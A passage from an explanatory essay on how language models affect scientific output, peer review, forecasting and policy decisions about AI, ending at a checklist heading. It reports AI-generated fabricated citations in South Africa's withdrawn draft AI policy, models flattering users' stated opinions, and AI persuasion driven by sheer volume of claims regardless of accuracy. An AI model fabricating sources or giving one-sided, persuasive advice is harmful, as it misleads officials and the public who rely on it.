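The group can then treat the model as one more member. If the 50 analysts submit their own estimates and someone adds the model's as the fifty-first, the typical error of the average stays at 1.4% instead of rising to 4.1%. The group can give the model's estimate more weight if the model has a good record on similar questions. Members may revise their estimates after seeing the model's answer, but the group should keep both the original and revised estimates. If the revised estimates are closer together and nobody can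 name the new evidence behind the change, the group should not become more confident.

When a group cannot avoid using a model, for example because there is too much to read, it can divide the work so that members do not all depend on the same output. One member might search with a model, another follow citations by hand, and a third interview specialists. Even partial independence helps. If only half of the 50 analysts consulted the model, the error of the average would be 2.3%.

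A group that often makes estimates can use 30 or more past questions with known answers to calculate how strongly its members' errors correlate, then put the average correlation into the formula. The result will be rough, but it may persuade a panel of 12 that its members have the equivalent of three independent opinions.

When a term is contested, each group member should write a definition of it before classifying anything, and someone should ask the model for several competing definitions instead of a verdict. The group should publish, with its conclusion, how many members formed a view without a model and which models the others used. Without this information, a reader who sees two groups reach the same conclusion cannot tell whether the second group's conclusion adds evidence.

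## Judging the effect on research as a whole

Experiments on groups last minutes or hours, and few of their participants are scientists, so researchers have studied millions of papers to find out whether language models are changing whole fields. But a field can publish more without learning more. Suppose a team of nutrition researchers used to write one paper about each survey it ran and now writes four, one for each age group. The team has collected no more data than before, but readers have four papers to check instead of one.

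A field makes progress when it settles open questions, when its predictions improve, or when its results hold up as others build on them. These signs can take years to appear, so studies of recent changes mostly rely on measures available sooner, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to progress.

| Measure | What it can show | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author | How fast people finish papers | Splitting one result across several papers |
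| Acceptance by a journal or conference | Whether a few experts thought a paper good enough | Which reviewers a paper happens to get |
| Citations | Whether others noticed a paper | Fashion, or the size of the field |
| Range of topics | Whether a field is spreading out or converging | Shared wording, or a breakthrough that draws people in |
| Revisions | Whether authors responded to comments | Reminders and trivial corrections |
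| Replications | Whether results hold up | Which results people choose to repeat |

### More papers per author

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to estimate how much of each newer abstract a model had written. They counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which the estimate for one of that author's abstracts exceeded a threshold.

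The output of authors who adopted language models rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not adopted them. Across groups of authors, the rise ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This pattern makes sense if models save the most time for people who write in a second language.

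However, this way of dating adoption exaggerates the rise, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026). Suppose an author posts an average of two papers a month, varying randomly, and a useless detector flags one paper in five at random. By definition, the month before her first flag contains no flagged paper. Such months tend to have fewer papers, averaging 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. After the first flag, her monthly average is 2 again, so her output seems to rise by 25% although her underlying rate hasn't changed.

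Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis with flags unrelated to AI. Their reproduction of the original result gave an average rise of 0.36 on the study's logarithmic scale. Flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30.

The original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that the error is real but explains only part of the rise. The size of the error depends on how many papers the detector flags. When the team flagged papers at random at the same rate, they found a smaller rise than with the detector. They also used 2023 papers to identify adopters, then compared the adopters' output in early 2024 with early 2022. It had grown by 17% or 25%, depending on the threshold, while the same comparison before ChatGPT showed no growth.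 Their most cautious estimate is about 7%.

These lower figures are more credible than the original ones, but they do not show that language models caused the rise. A scientist who wins a large grant and hires three students may, as a result, both start using ChatGPT and publish more. The data also end in mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current models.

Even if research output really increases, papers could become less thorough. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) analyses a researcher who has an AI tool that makes no errors and costs almost nothing. She first finds out whether a project is promising, then does the minimum needed to publish it, and then improves the paper until her time is worth more elsewhere. If the tool speeds up either of the first two stages, her time becomes more valuable, so she stops improving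 the paper sooner. For example, in the week that an extra robustness check takes, she might once have completed a tenth of a new paper but could now complete a fifth. Papers become more thorough only when the tool speeds up the improvements, such as by running that check in an hour.

In this model, the researcher produces more scientific value per year in every case, so a field doesn't necessarily learn less when its papers are less thorough. But the model leaves out her readers, who have to do the checks she skipped or trust the result without them.

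### What polished writing now indicates

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether complex writing, meaning long sentences and long words, still goes with good research. Among preprints without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among preprints with such signs, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

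The likely explanation is that researchers with weak papers can now easily get complex prose from a model. Another is that some reviewers recognize a chatbot's style and mark the paper down whatever its content. Either would make elaborate prose a poor guide to quality, but only the first would mean that the research itself was weak.

### Wider reading and narrower topics

Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence against the common worry that models send everyone to the same famous papers. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open books 26.3% more often, and to open slightly newer and less-cited papers, compared with those who came through Google. Adopters were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and no more famous. These changes are modest, and citing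 a work does not prove that the author read it.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. The study, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A program read titles and abstracts to find papers that used AI as a research method. Most of the tools it found, such as programs that learn to classify images or group data, are much older than ChatGPT. The analysis of the period since 2023 is preliminary. A biologist who trained a neural network to count cells would count as an AI user, but one who had ChatGPT write her whole paper would not unless the title or abstract revealed it.

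Scientists who used AI in this sense published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which means many people were working near the same popular result without engaging with each other's work. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to AI methods working best on subjects that already have plenty of data.

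The threefold difference in output may be inflated in much the same way as the original estimates for language models. A scientist with 30 papers has more chances to have used AI in one of them than a scientist with three. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, though they do not claim to have proved that AI caused it. The narrowing was found by comparing AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, far too small a share to narrow science noticeably. Some of the measured similarity may also arise because AI papers share a method and its vocabulary.

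Individual scientists seem to be publishing more outside their main fields. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average share of papers outside an author's main field rose from 39.7% in 2022 to 44.6% in 2025. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that use AI methods combine ideas in more novel ways on average, though this depends on how they use them.

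A field can narrow even as each researcher in it covers more topics. Suppose ten researchers each work on a different topic, and then all move half of their work to the same eleventh topic. Each now covers two topics instead of one and probably reads more widely. But the chance that two randomly chosen papers by different researchers are on the same topic has risen from zero to 25%.

### A randomized experiment with 31,000 papers

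None of these studies assigned AI use at random. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did, for 31,020 preprints first posted on arXiv in early 2024. For half of the preprints, the team emailed the authors a link to AI-generated comments on the paper, along with suggested titles and grammar corrections. It did not contact the other authors. The team then counted the revised versions that appeared within a month.

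Papers in the group that got comments averaged 0.044 revisions, compared with 0.039 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments must have been larger. Among authors who had shown little sign of AI use beforehand, those who received comments also used it slightly more over the next year. The estimated AI-written share of their abstracts averaged 15.0%, compared with 14.2% in the control group.

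The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that AI feedback can change what scientists do, but it does not show that the changes made papers better. Because the control group got no email, the email itself may have reminded some authors to post a correction they had been putting off. An exploratory comparison of the revisions found hints of more substantive changes, which a reminder alone would hardly explain. The effect was clear among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, and undetectable among others. This pattern is consistent with comments mattering most to people who have few colleagues to ask, but the subgroup estimates are too rough to establish it.

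### Trends that continued after 2022

If language models had transformed science, trends in published papers should have changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

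Vocabulary changed after 2022, but most other trends continued. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became sharply more frequent, including "underscore", and 199 became rarer, including "good". The range of topics barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it had been shrinking since 2015, long before ChatGPT. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike after 2022, but removing 105 standard phrases about licensing, data and authors' roles eliminated most of this effect.

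The clearest exception was the number of papers in computer science. North American authors' annual output had grown by about 1,200 papers a year, and after 2022 it grew by 3,500 a year. In Asia, the yearly increase rose from about 1,000 to 4,500. The boom in AI as a subject of research may account for much of the faster growth.

The study's main tests could have missed quite large changes, because each used 11 yearly figures, only three of them from after 2022. For example, the variety of words in computer science papers grew 64% faster after 2022 than before, but the test could not distinguish this from no change. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in the range of topics, but much weaker evidence that nothing is changing.

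More recent figures suggest that a large change may have begun since. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), authors posted 36.8% more mathematics preprints between January and August 2026 than the trend before 2022 would predict. The number was also 11.9% higher than in a weighted mix of other fields that had closely matched mathematics until the end of 2025. AI has probably raised output in those fields too, so the second figure may understate its effect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August, though authors may also have become more willing to disclose it. Mathematics is the field where Bekkerman and colleagues found almost no change in vocabulary, so studies that look for words chatbots use unusually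 often could easily miss a change there.

### Why the findings can all hold

The large studies differ in what they count as AI use, when they looked and what they measured.

| Source | What counts as AI use | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Abstracts worded like GPT-3.5's | 2018 to mid-2024 | Adopters publish more and cite more widely |
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods named in titles or abstracts | 1980 to 2025 | AI papers cover a narrower range |
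| Wang and colleagues | One emailed set of AI comments | 2024 to 2025 | Slightly more revisions |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | None; compares years before and after 2022 | 2015 to 2025 | Most trends continue |

A clear change among adopters can be almost invisible across a whole field. If 20% of authors adopt a model and each then writes 20% more papers, total output rises by 4%. That is less than one year's normal growth, which Bergstrom and Gross put at about 5% in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026).

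Detection methods also become less accurate over time. The word "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 will miss many people who use newer models or edit the output, and count them as non-users. If these people also write more, the measured difference between users and non-users shrinks.

None of these studies measures whether the papers' conclusions are true. Adopters could be publishing more results that are correct, more mistakes, or both. The studies also don't rule out the homogenization seen in laboratory experiments, since a model could lead many authors to interpret their results in the same way without changing their topics.

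### The strain on peer review

Every extra paper needs reviewers, whether or not it adds knowledge. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. With three reviews per paper and two hours per review, the 2026 submissions would have taken about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. Review was unreliable before language models too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the second rejected about half of those the first accepted.

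Bergstrom and Gross use a mathematical model to explain how a heavier load can lead to an even heavier one. An author submits to a prestigious journal when her chance of acceptance, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the effort of submitting. If acceptance is worth five times the effort, she submits whenever her chance is above 20%.

Suppose an author's paper falls 1.5 points short of a journal's standard. If review scores typically differ from a paper's true quality by 1 point, she has a 7% chance of acceptance and sends the paper elsewhere. If the reviewers are overworked or less expert and their scores are typically off by 2 points, her chance is 23% and she submits. The journal has to raise its standard to avoid accepting too many papers, which removes some of her advantage, but in this model of peer review more authors still submit. Their papers add to the reviewers' load, so reviews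 get worse and even weaker papers become worth submitting.

Language models could start this cycle by making papers easier to prepare. In the model of the cycle, peer review settles at a new balance with more submissions and less accurate reviews, so it need not collapse. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) also predicts that if reviews become less accurate as submissions grow, a conference will accept worse papers. Neither model measures how fast this is happening.

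Readers have a similar problem. In *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), a reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it because of its author's reputation. Suppose using a correct result gains her 1, using a false one loses her 2, and the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.2. She then checks papers by authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time, ignores those below that range and trusts those above it. If a large increase in papers raises the effort of checking to 0.5, she checks only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. As a result, she ignores more papers by unknown authors and trusts more papers by well-known authors without checking them.

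Reputation already influences reviewers. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only its Nobel laureate co-author's name, compared with 65% when they saw only a junior co-author's name. If reviewers rely more on reputation as polished prose loses its value, authors who write in a second language may lose some of what they gained from AI.

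AI could reverse this if it reduced the work of checking papers faster than the work of writing them. But using AI as a reviewer can filter out the papers that would correct its mistakes. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, while papers written with an AI all repeat its answer. When that answer is wrong, most papers on the question are still right if fewer than 37.5% were written with the AI. If an AI reviewer also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, this limit falls to about 17%. AI comments sent to authors, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, carry less of this risk because they don't decide what gets published.

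Conferences have mostly responded by limiting submissions. For 2027, the International Conference on Learning Representations will allow at most 20 per author and restrict authors who have never published at a major venue. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the restriction on new authors saved only about 4% of reviewing hours, and 76% of the papers it blocked came from the newest authors.

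They propose that authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, and that only the highest-ranked papers get full reviews. In the simulation, this took little more than half the hours and accepted far more of the good papers. But the simulation assumed that placing a summary in a ranking is as accurate as one full review. An AI would draft the summaries and the authors would approve them, so a weak paper could look strong until its full review, and a good paper with a dull summary might never get one. A conference should test the method on a sample of papers before adopting it.

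Bergstrom and Gross suggest paying reviewers and forwarding the reviews of rejected papers to the next journal. Forwarding reviews seems the safer first step because it saves work without making anyone's judgement less careful.

### Testing directly whether a field is learning

To find out whether a field is learning more, researchers could draw 100 papers at random from 2021 and 100 from 2026, hide the authors and dates, and have specialists try to reproduce each main result. The specialists should also note which papers report essentially the same finding, so that four papers based on one survey don't count as four discoveries.

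Suppose a field published 1,000 papers in 2021, of which 70% hold up, and 2,000 in 2026, of which 40% do. The total number of papers would show only that output had doubled. The number of sound papers rose from 700 to 800, so the field may be learning slightly more. But the number of unsound papers rose from 300 to 1,200, so a paper picked at random is twice as likely to be unsound.

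## Informing collective decisions about transformative AI

When a government decides whether to slow AI development, what to regulate or when to trust an AI system with public services, it has to act before most of the evidence is in. It also cannot make the same decision twice to compare the results, whereas specialists can return to 100 old papers and find out which results held up.

Analysts who inform collective decisions about transformative AI use language models much as other researchers do, but their mistakes have wider effects. An economist who trusts a misleading summary mainly damages her own paper, while an analyst who puts the same summary into a brief on licensing AI companies may affect millions of people.

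She is also unlikely to find out how good the model's advice is. Imagine a ministry that makes five major decisions about AI in ten years, each on a model's advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the chance that it is right in exactly four of the five cases is 41%. If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 26%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely would, after four successes, put the odds at only about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the 80% rate. Even this assumes that people can tell afterwards which decisions were right. If a government delays a new system and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one or achieved nothing.

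Transformative AI has few precedents, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only two cases and neither involved machines that give advice. A language model that helps write a brief on AI regulation is also a product the regulation would affect, and the company that trained it has a stake in the brief's recommendations.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

Misplaced confidence does the most harm when a decision is irreversible. Take a regulator who must decide whether a company may publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can copy published weights, so the company can never take them back, whereas a regulator who waits a year can still approve publication later. Say that publishing now gains 1 unit over waiting if the model is safe and loses L units if it is not. If the model is safe with probability p, publishing now is better only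 when

L < p / (1 − p).

At 95% confidence, publishing is worthwhile as long as the possible loss is less than 19 times the gain. At 85%, the limit is about 6 times. Suppose the evidence supports 85%, but a long conversation with an agreeable model has raised the analyst's confidence to 95%. If the possible loss is between about 6 and 19 times the gain, she will recommend publication when the regulator should wait.

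Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Delaying a system that speeds up drug research may lead to deaths that earlier approval would have prevented, and a country that pauses alone may lose influence over those that continue. An analyst therefore has to work out what each option rules out, and cannot assume that caution always favors delay.

### Whether AI mainly helps where feedback is quick

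One worry about collective decisions about transformative AI is that the philosophical and strategic competence of leading models will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on AI safety for many years, discusses this worry in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

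Proponents of this view expect such a lag because models need far more practice than people do. Developers can give a model a million programming problems and check its answers automatically, but they have no comparable supply of technological revolutions with known outcomes. AI would then speed up mathematics, software and even the manipulation of people, which all offer quick feedback, while hardly improving anyone's judgement about what to do with the results. One proponent adds that he still cannot trust a model to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable. He sees almost no improvement in this, despite rapid advances in coding and mathematics.

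Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* raises the opposite possibility, that whatever makes a system superintelligent will also make it competent at philosophy by default. Others expect models to get better at noticing the limits of their own reasoning, which would help on any subject.

Testing models on philosophy or grand strategy cannot settle this, because there are no established answers to check theirs against. Forecasting provides a partial test, because it often requires judgement about people and institutions, and researchers can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. This takes much longer than running a program to see whether it works.

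### How well models forecast

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used a test they call Bench to the Future 2 to ask four models 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025. All four models had finished training before October. They could search only a stored collection of web pages, about 10,000 per question, so they could not look up what had happened. Liptay and colleagues work for FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters.

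They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.250 |
| Always gives the overall frequency of "yes" | about 0.20 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |

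Liptay and colleagues divide each score into components, from which the 0.20 follows. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore eliminated about a third of the error left when a forecaster knows only how often the answer is yes. Averaging the four models' forecasts improved on Claude's by 0.005, a small gain, as one would expect if their errors are correlated. FutureSearch's system, which combines several runs and corrects known biases, did better by 0.011, though the company may have tuned it too closely to these questions.

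Human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Claude's worst forecasts. They considered most high in quality despite the outcome, but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Claude tended to misjudge whether leaders would do what they had announced, or to overlook what they stood to gain.

In one case, a Nigerian union of university staff had begun a two-week warning strike. Its president said that the next phase would be total, with "no going back", but also that the union would meet again before deciding. Claude found the second statement but left it out of its final reasoning, and gave a 72% chance of a new national strike lasting at least a week. The union suspended the strike and signed an agreement in December. FutureSearch's system had given a 30% chance, partly because the negotiations were making progress and universities would soon close for Christmas.

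The other case concerned a Brazilian recycling and reuse bill that had stalled all year. Claude gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house, but the house passed it 12 days before the United Nations climate summit opened in Brazil. Claude had never considered why the government might suddenly want the bill, and none of its 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate.

Advice on AI also requires judging whether stated commitments are sincere and whether past frequencies still apply. A company's promise to stop training if its models become dangerous may be a real commitment or a way to prevent regulation. A government that vows never to slow down may be bargaining. The reviewers also found that Claude sometimes extrapolated from past frequencies after something had disrupted the process that produced them, and transformative AI would disrupt many such processes at once.

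Running the same model again is a poor way to check its answers. On 200 questions selected for difficulty, all eight runs of Claude gave probabilities on the wrong side of 50% for 89 questions and on the right side for only 36. Some of those 89 outcomes were probably just unlikely, but agreement among the eight runs clearly did not make an answer reliable.

Models have also outperformed managers at a business judgement. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), models compared pairs of technology ventures, drawn from 30 that were raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, and predicted which of each pair would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while the correlations for 346 managers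 and three trained investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. With only 30 ventures, the 0.74 is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, and choosing the best of many models after the results are known tends to overstate its ability. Crowdfunding campaigns also end quickly and have many precedents, so even a pessimist would expect models to do well on this strategic question.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

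Newer models have overtaken the ones used in both studies. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI systems likely forecast as well on that benchmark as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

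Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. A system can score well by staying close to that price, so parity with superforecasters on these questions is weak evidence of anyone's independent judgement. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the tested forecasters scored worse than the price, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, so parity may still hold.

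*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that on about a quarter of its questions, agents built on eight leading models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. This is less bad for the models than it sounds, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% would also do worse than 50% on a quarter of questions, those where the less likely outcome occurs.

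In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen gives a plausible reason for the models' success. He used to think forecasting depended mainly on judgement gained from living in the world. He now believes that people often use judgement because they lack time for analysis, and that a model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. It can then base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies.

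This progress counts against the strongest version of the argument about feedback, because forecasters found a way to get feedback quickly. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how the company tests each change to its system on 1,907 past questions and gets the results within hours, whereas a live tournament would take months. But the method needs many questions whose answers are already known. Even with 1,810 of them, FutureSearch could measure its lead of 0.010 over the best single model only to within about 0.003. There are no past transitions to transformative AI to test a system on.

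Analysts would still be wrong to ignore these forecasts. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* describes both too little and too much trust in information from AI as problems. An analyst who needs to know whether a bill will pass by March should probably consult a good AI forecaster and have a reason if she disagrees with its forecast.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

Most forecasting tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a minister wants to know what will happen if she acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there still consider models worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

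Even a correct conditional forecast can suggest the wrong policy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is more dangerous than most people think. If it is, warning signs appear and a licensing law has an 80% chance of passing. The chance of a serious accident is then 50% without the law and 40% with it. If AI is less dangerous, the law has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance of an accident is 10% without it and 8% with it. The law reduces the risk by a fifth in both cases. But a forecaster who knew only these probabilities would correctly give a 33% chance of an accident if the law passes and 13% if it does not, because the law is much more likely to pass when AI is more dangerous. A minister who saw only those two forecasts could wrongly conclude that the law makes accidents more likely.

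A forecaster who wants to know whether a law caused an outcome has to compare cases that are alike except for that law. A language model can work through far more combinations of circumstances than a person can, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the result.

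Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. FutureSearch found that Claude Opus 4.8 forecast equally well in two software setups when the outcome was 30 days away. At 60 days, its Brier score was 0.154 in one setup and between 0.143 and 0.145 in the other. If a change of software can affect accuracy at two months, success at that range cannot guarantee much about forecasts over 20 years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that experience with short-term questions could even be harmful, because forecasters learn from them that things usually change more slowly than expected, which may be a bad rule over decades.

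### How far expert opinion on AI lagged

Forecasters of AI progress seem to have fallen into this habit. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, although their methods work well in other fields. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) that year, and it did. The essay also cites a long list of other failures compiled by the writer Benjamin Todd.

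Even forecasts about AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated from published trends that AI would match top professional forecasters in about six months, and noted that several people in the field thought this too cautious. Less than two months later, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, although one tournament does not show that AI has matched the top professionals.

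A forecast can also be badly wrong even if most of its assumptions are sound. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power an AI would need to match human abilities, and how quickly the available power was growing. Her forecast centered on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with anticipating the current boom but argues that her date was about 20 years too late. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate. A 10¹²-fold increase in effective computing power takes 36 years if the power grows tenfold every three years, but 18 years if it grows tenfold every 18 months.

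Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best result was 40.7%. But the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that some influential forecasts greatly overestimated progress on real work. It says that, according to figures from inside OpenAI, the length of task the company's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve quickly on well-defined problems and more slowly on messy ones. An analyst therefore has to know which kind of progress matters for the decision. A rule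 on AI-assisted hacking may depend on skills close to those a benchmark tests, while a plan for mass unemployment depends on how well models do ordinary work.

Experts also disagree about how much the misses should count. Some cited in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* point out that events given a 5% probability should happen 5% of the time. They also note that AI abilities tend to rise together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to one big mistake. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting a little, fails in this field. Both explanations give decision-makers reason to prepare for progress well outside the range experts consider likely.

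### Possible bias on the subject of AI

A language model learns about AI largely from text written before its training ended, much of it about weaker systems. Before OpenAI's o3, the best AI score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 2%. A model trained on text from that time would probably, without web search, describe its problems as almost out of reach for AI. Search provides newer facts, but the model may still interpret them with outdated assumptions. Asking the model to assume rapid progress doesn't necessarily help either. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say that a model told to do this gives higher numbers for everything about AI without really working out what would follow.

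Old training data would usually make a model too conservative about AI. Commercial interests could bias it in a different way, because developers decide which replies to reward and have an incentive to discourage those that present their products as dangerous or recommend strict rules. That incentive does not prove that any developer has acted on it, and a company that wants strict rules for its competitors could have the opposite motive.

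An analyst can test whether a model favors its own developer over a competitor. She writes 20 short descriptions of safety incidents and asks the model to rate how serious each one is, once with the developer's name and once with the competitor's, in separate conversations. If the model has no preference and never rates both versions of an incident the same, it should rate the developer's version as less serious in about ten pairs. It would do so in 16 or more pairs only about 0.6% of the time. Even then, the two companies' records may justify some difference. The test also cannot detect a bias that favors AI companies in general, so she needs people outside the industry to rate the same incidents for comparison.

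A model trained on people's ratings may learn to write what raters reward, and so give policy advice that looks balanced and thorough even when the evidence is one-sided. On a question with weak feedback, the raters could not have known the right answer either.

### Persuasion of voters and officials

Models can influence a decision by persuading the people who make it, as well as by informing an analyst. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss political issues by text with either an AI or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated conversation. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

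The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

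This should concern anyone who judges a brief by how many facts it contains. It also gives developers influence, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers would keep this influence even if everyone had equal access to the best models.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI than after a neutral conversation, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvasser had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring about public opinion over the years, but much less so about a vote held the same afternoon, because an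 irreversible decision would stand even after the effect had faded.

The persuasive models in these experiments had instructions to take a side, unlike an ordinary assistant that an official might use to discuss a policy. But if she states her opinion first, she may still get one-sided arguments. Knowledge of the issue offers only partial protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

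### South Africa's draft AI policy

Unchecked AI output appears to have reached at least one draft national policy on AI. South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft in the spring of 2026, and the government published it on April 10 for two months of public comment. It proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, tax breaks and subsidies, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

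SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that an internal inquiry confirmed that the draft cited fictitious sources. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it on April 26. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

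The known harm was delay and embarrassment, and these reports contain no evidence that the invented sources changed what the draft proposed. Still, the draft had passed through a ministry and the Cabinet before a journalist found an error that anyone could have found by looking up the references. A poor judgement about what a regulator could achieve would have been much harder to notice. Outsiders were able to examine this draft because it was opened for public comment, which may not happen with decisions made in secret or during an emergency.

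### A checklist for briefing a decision-maker

An analyst who has used a model to prepare advice on AI can go through these steps before she sends it.

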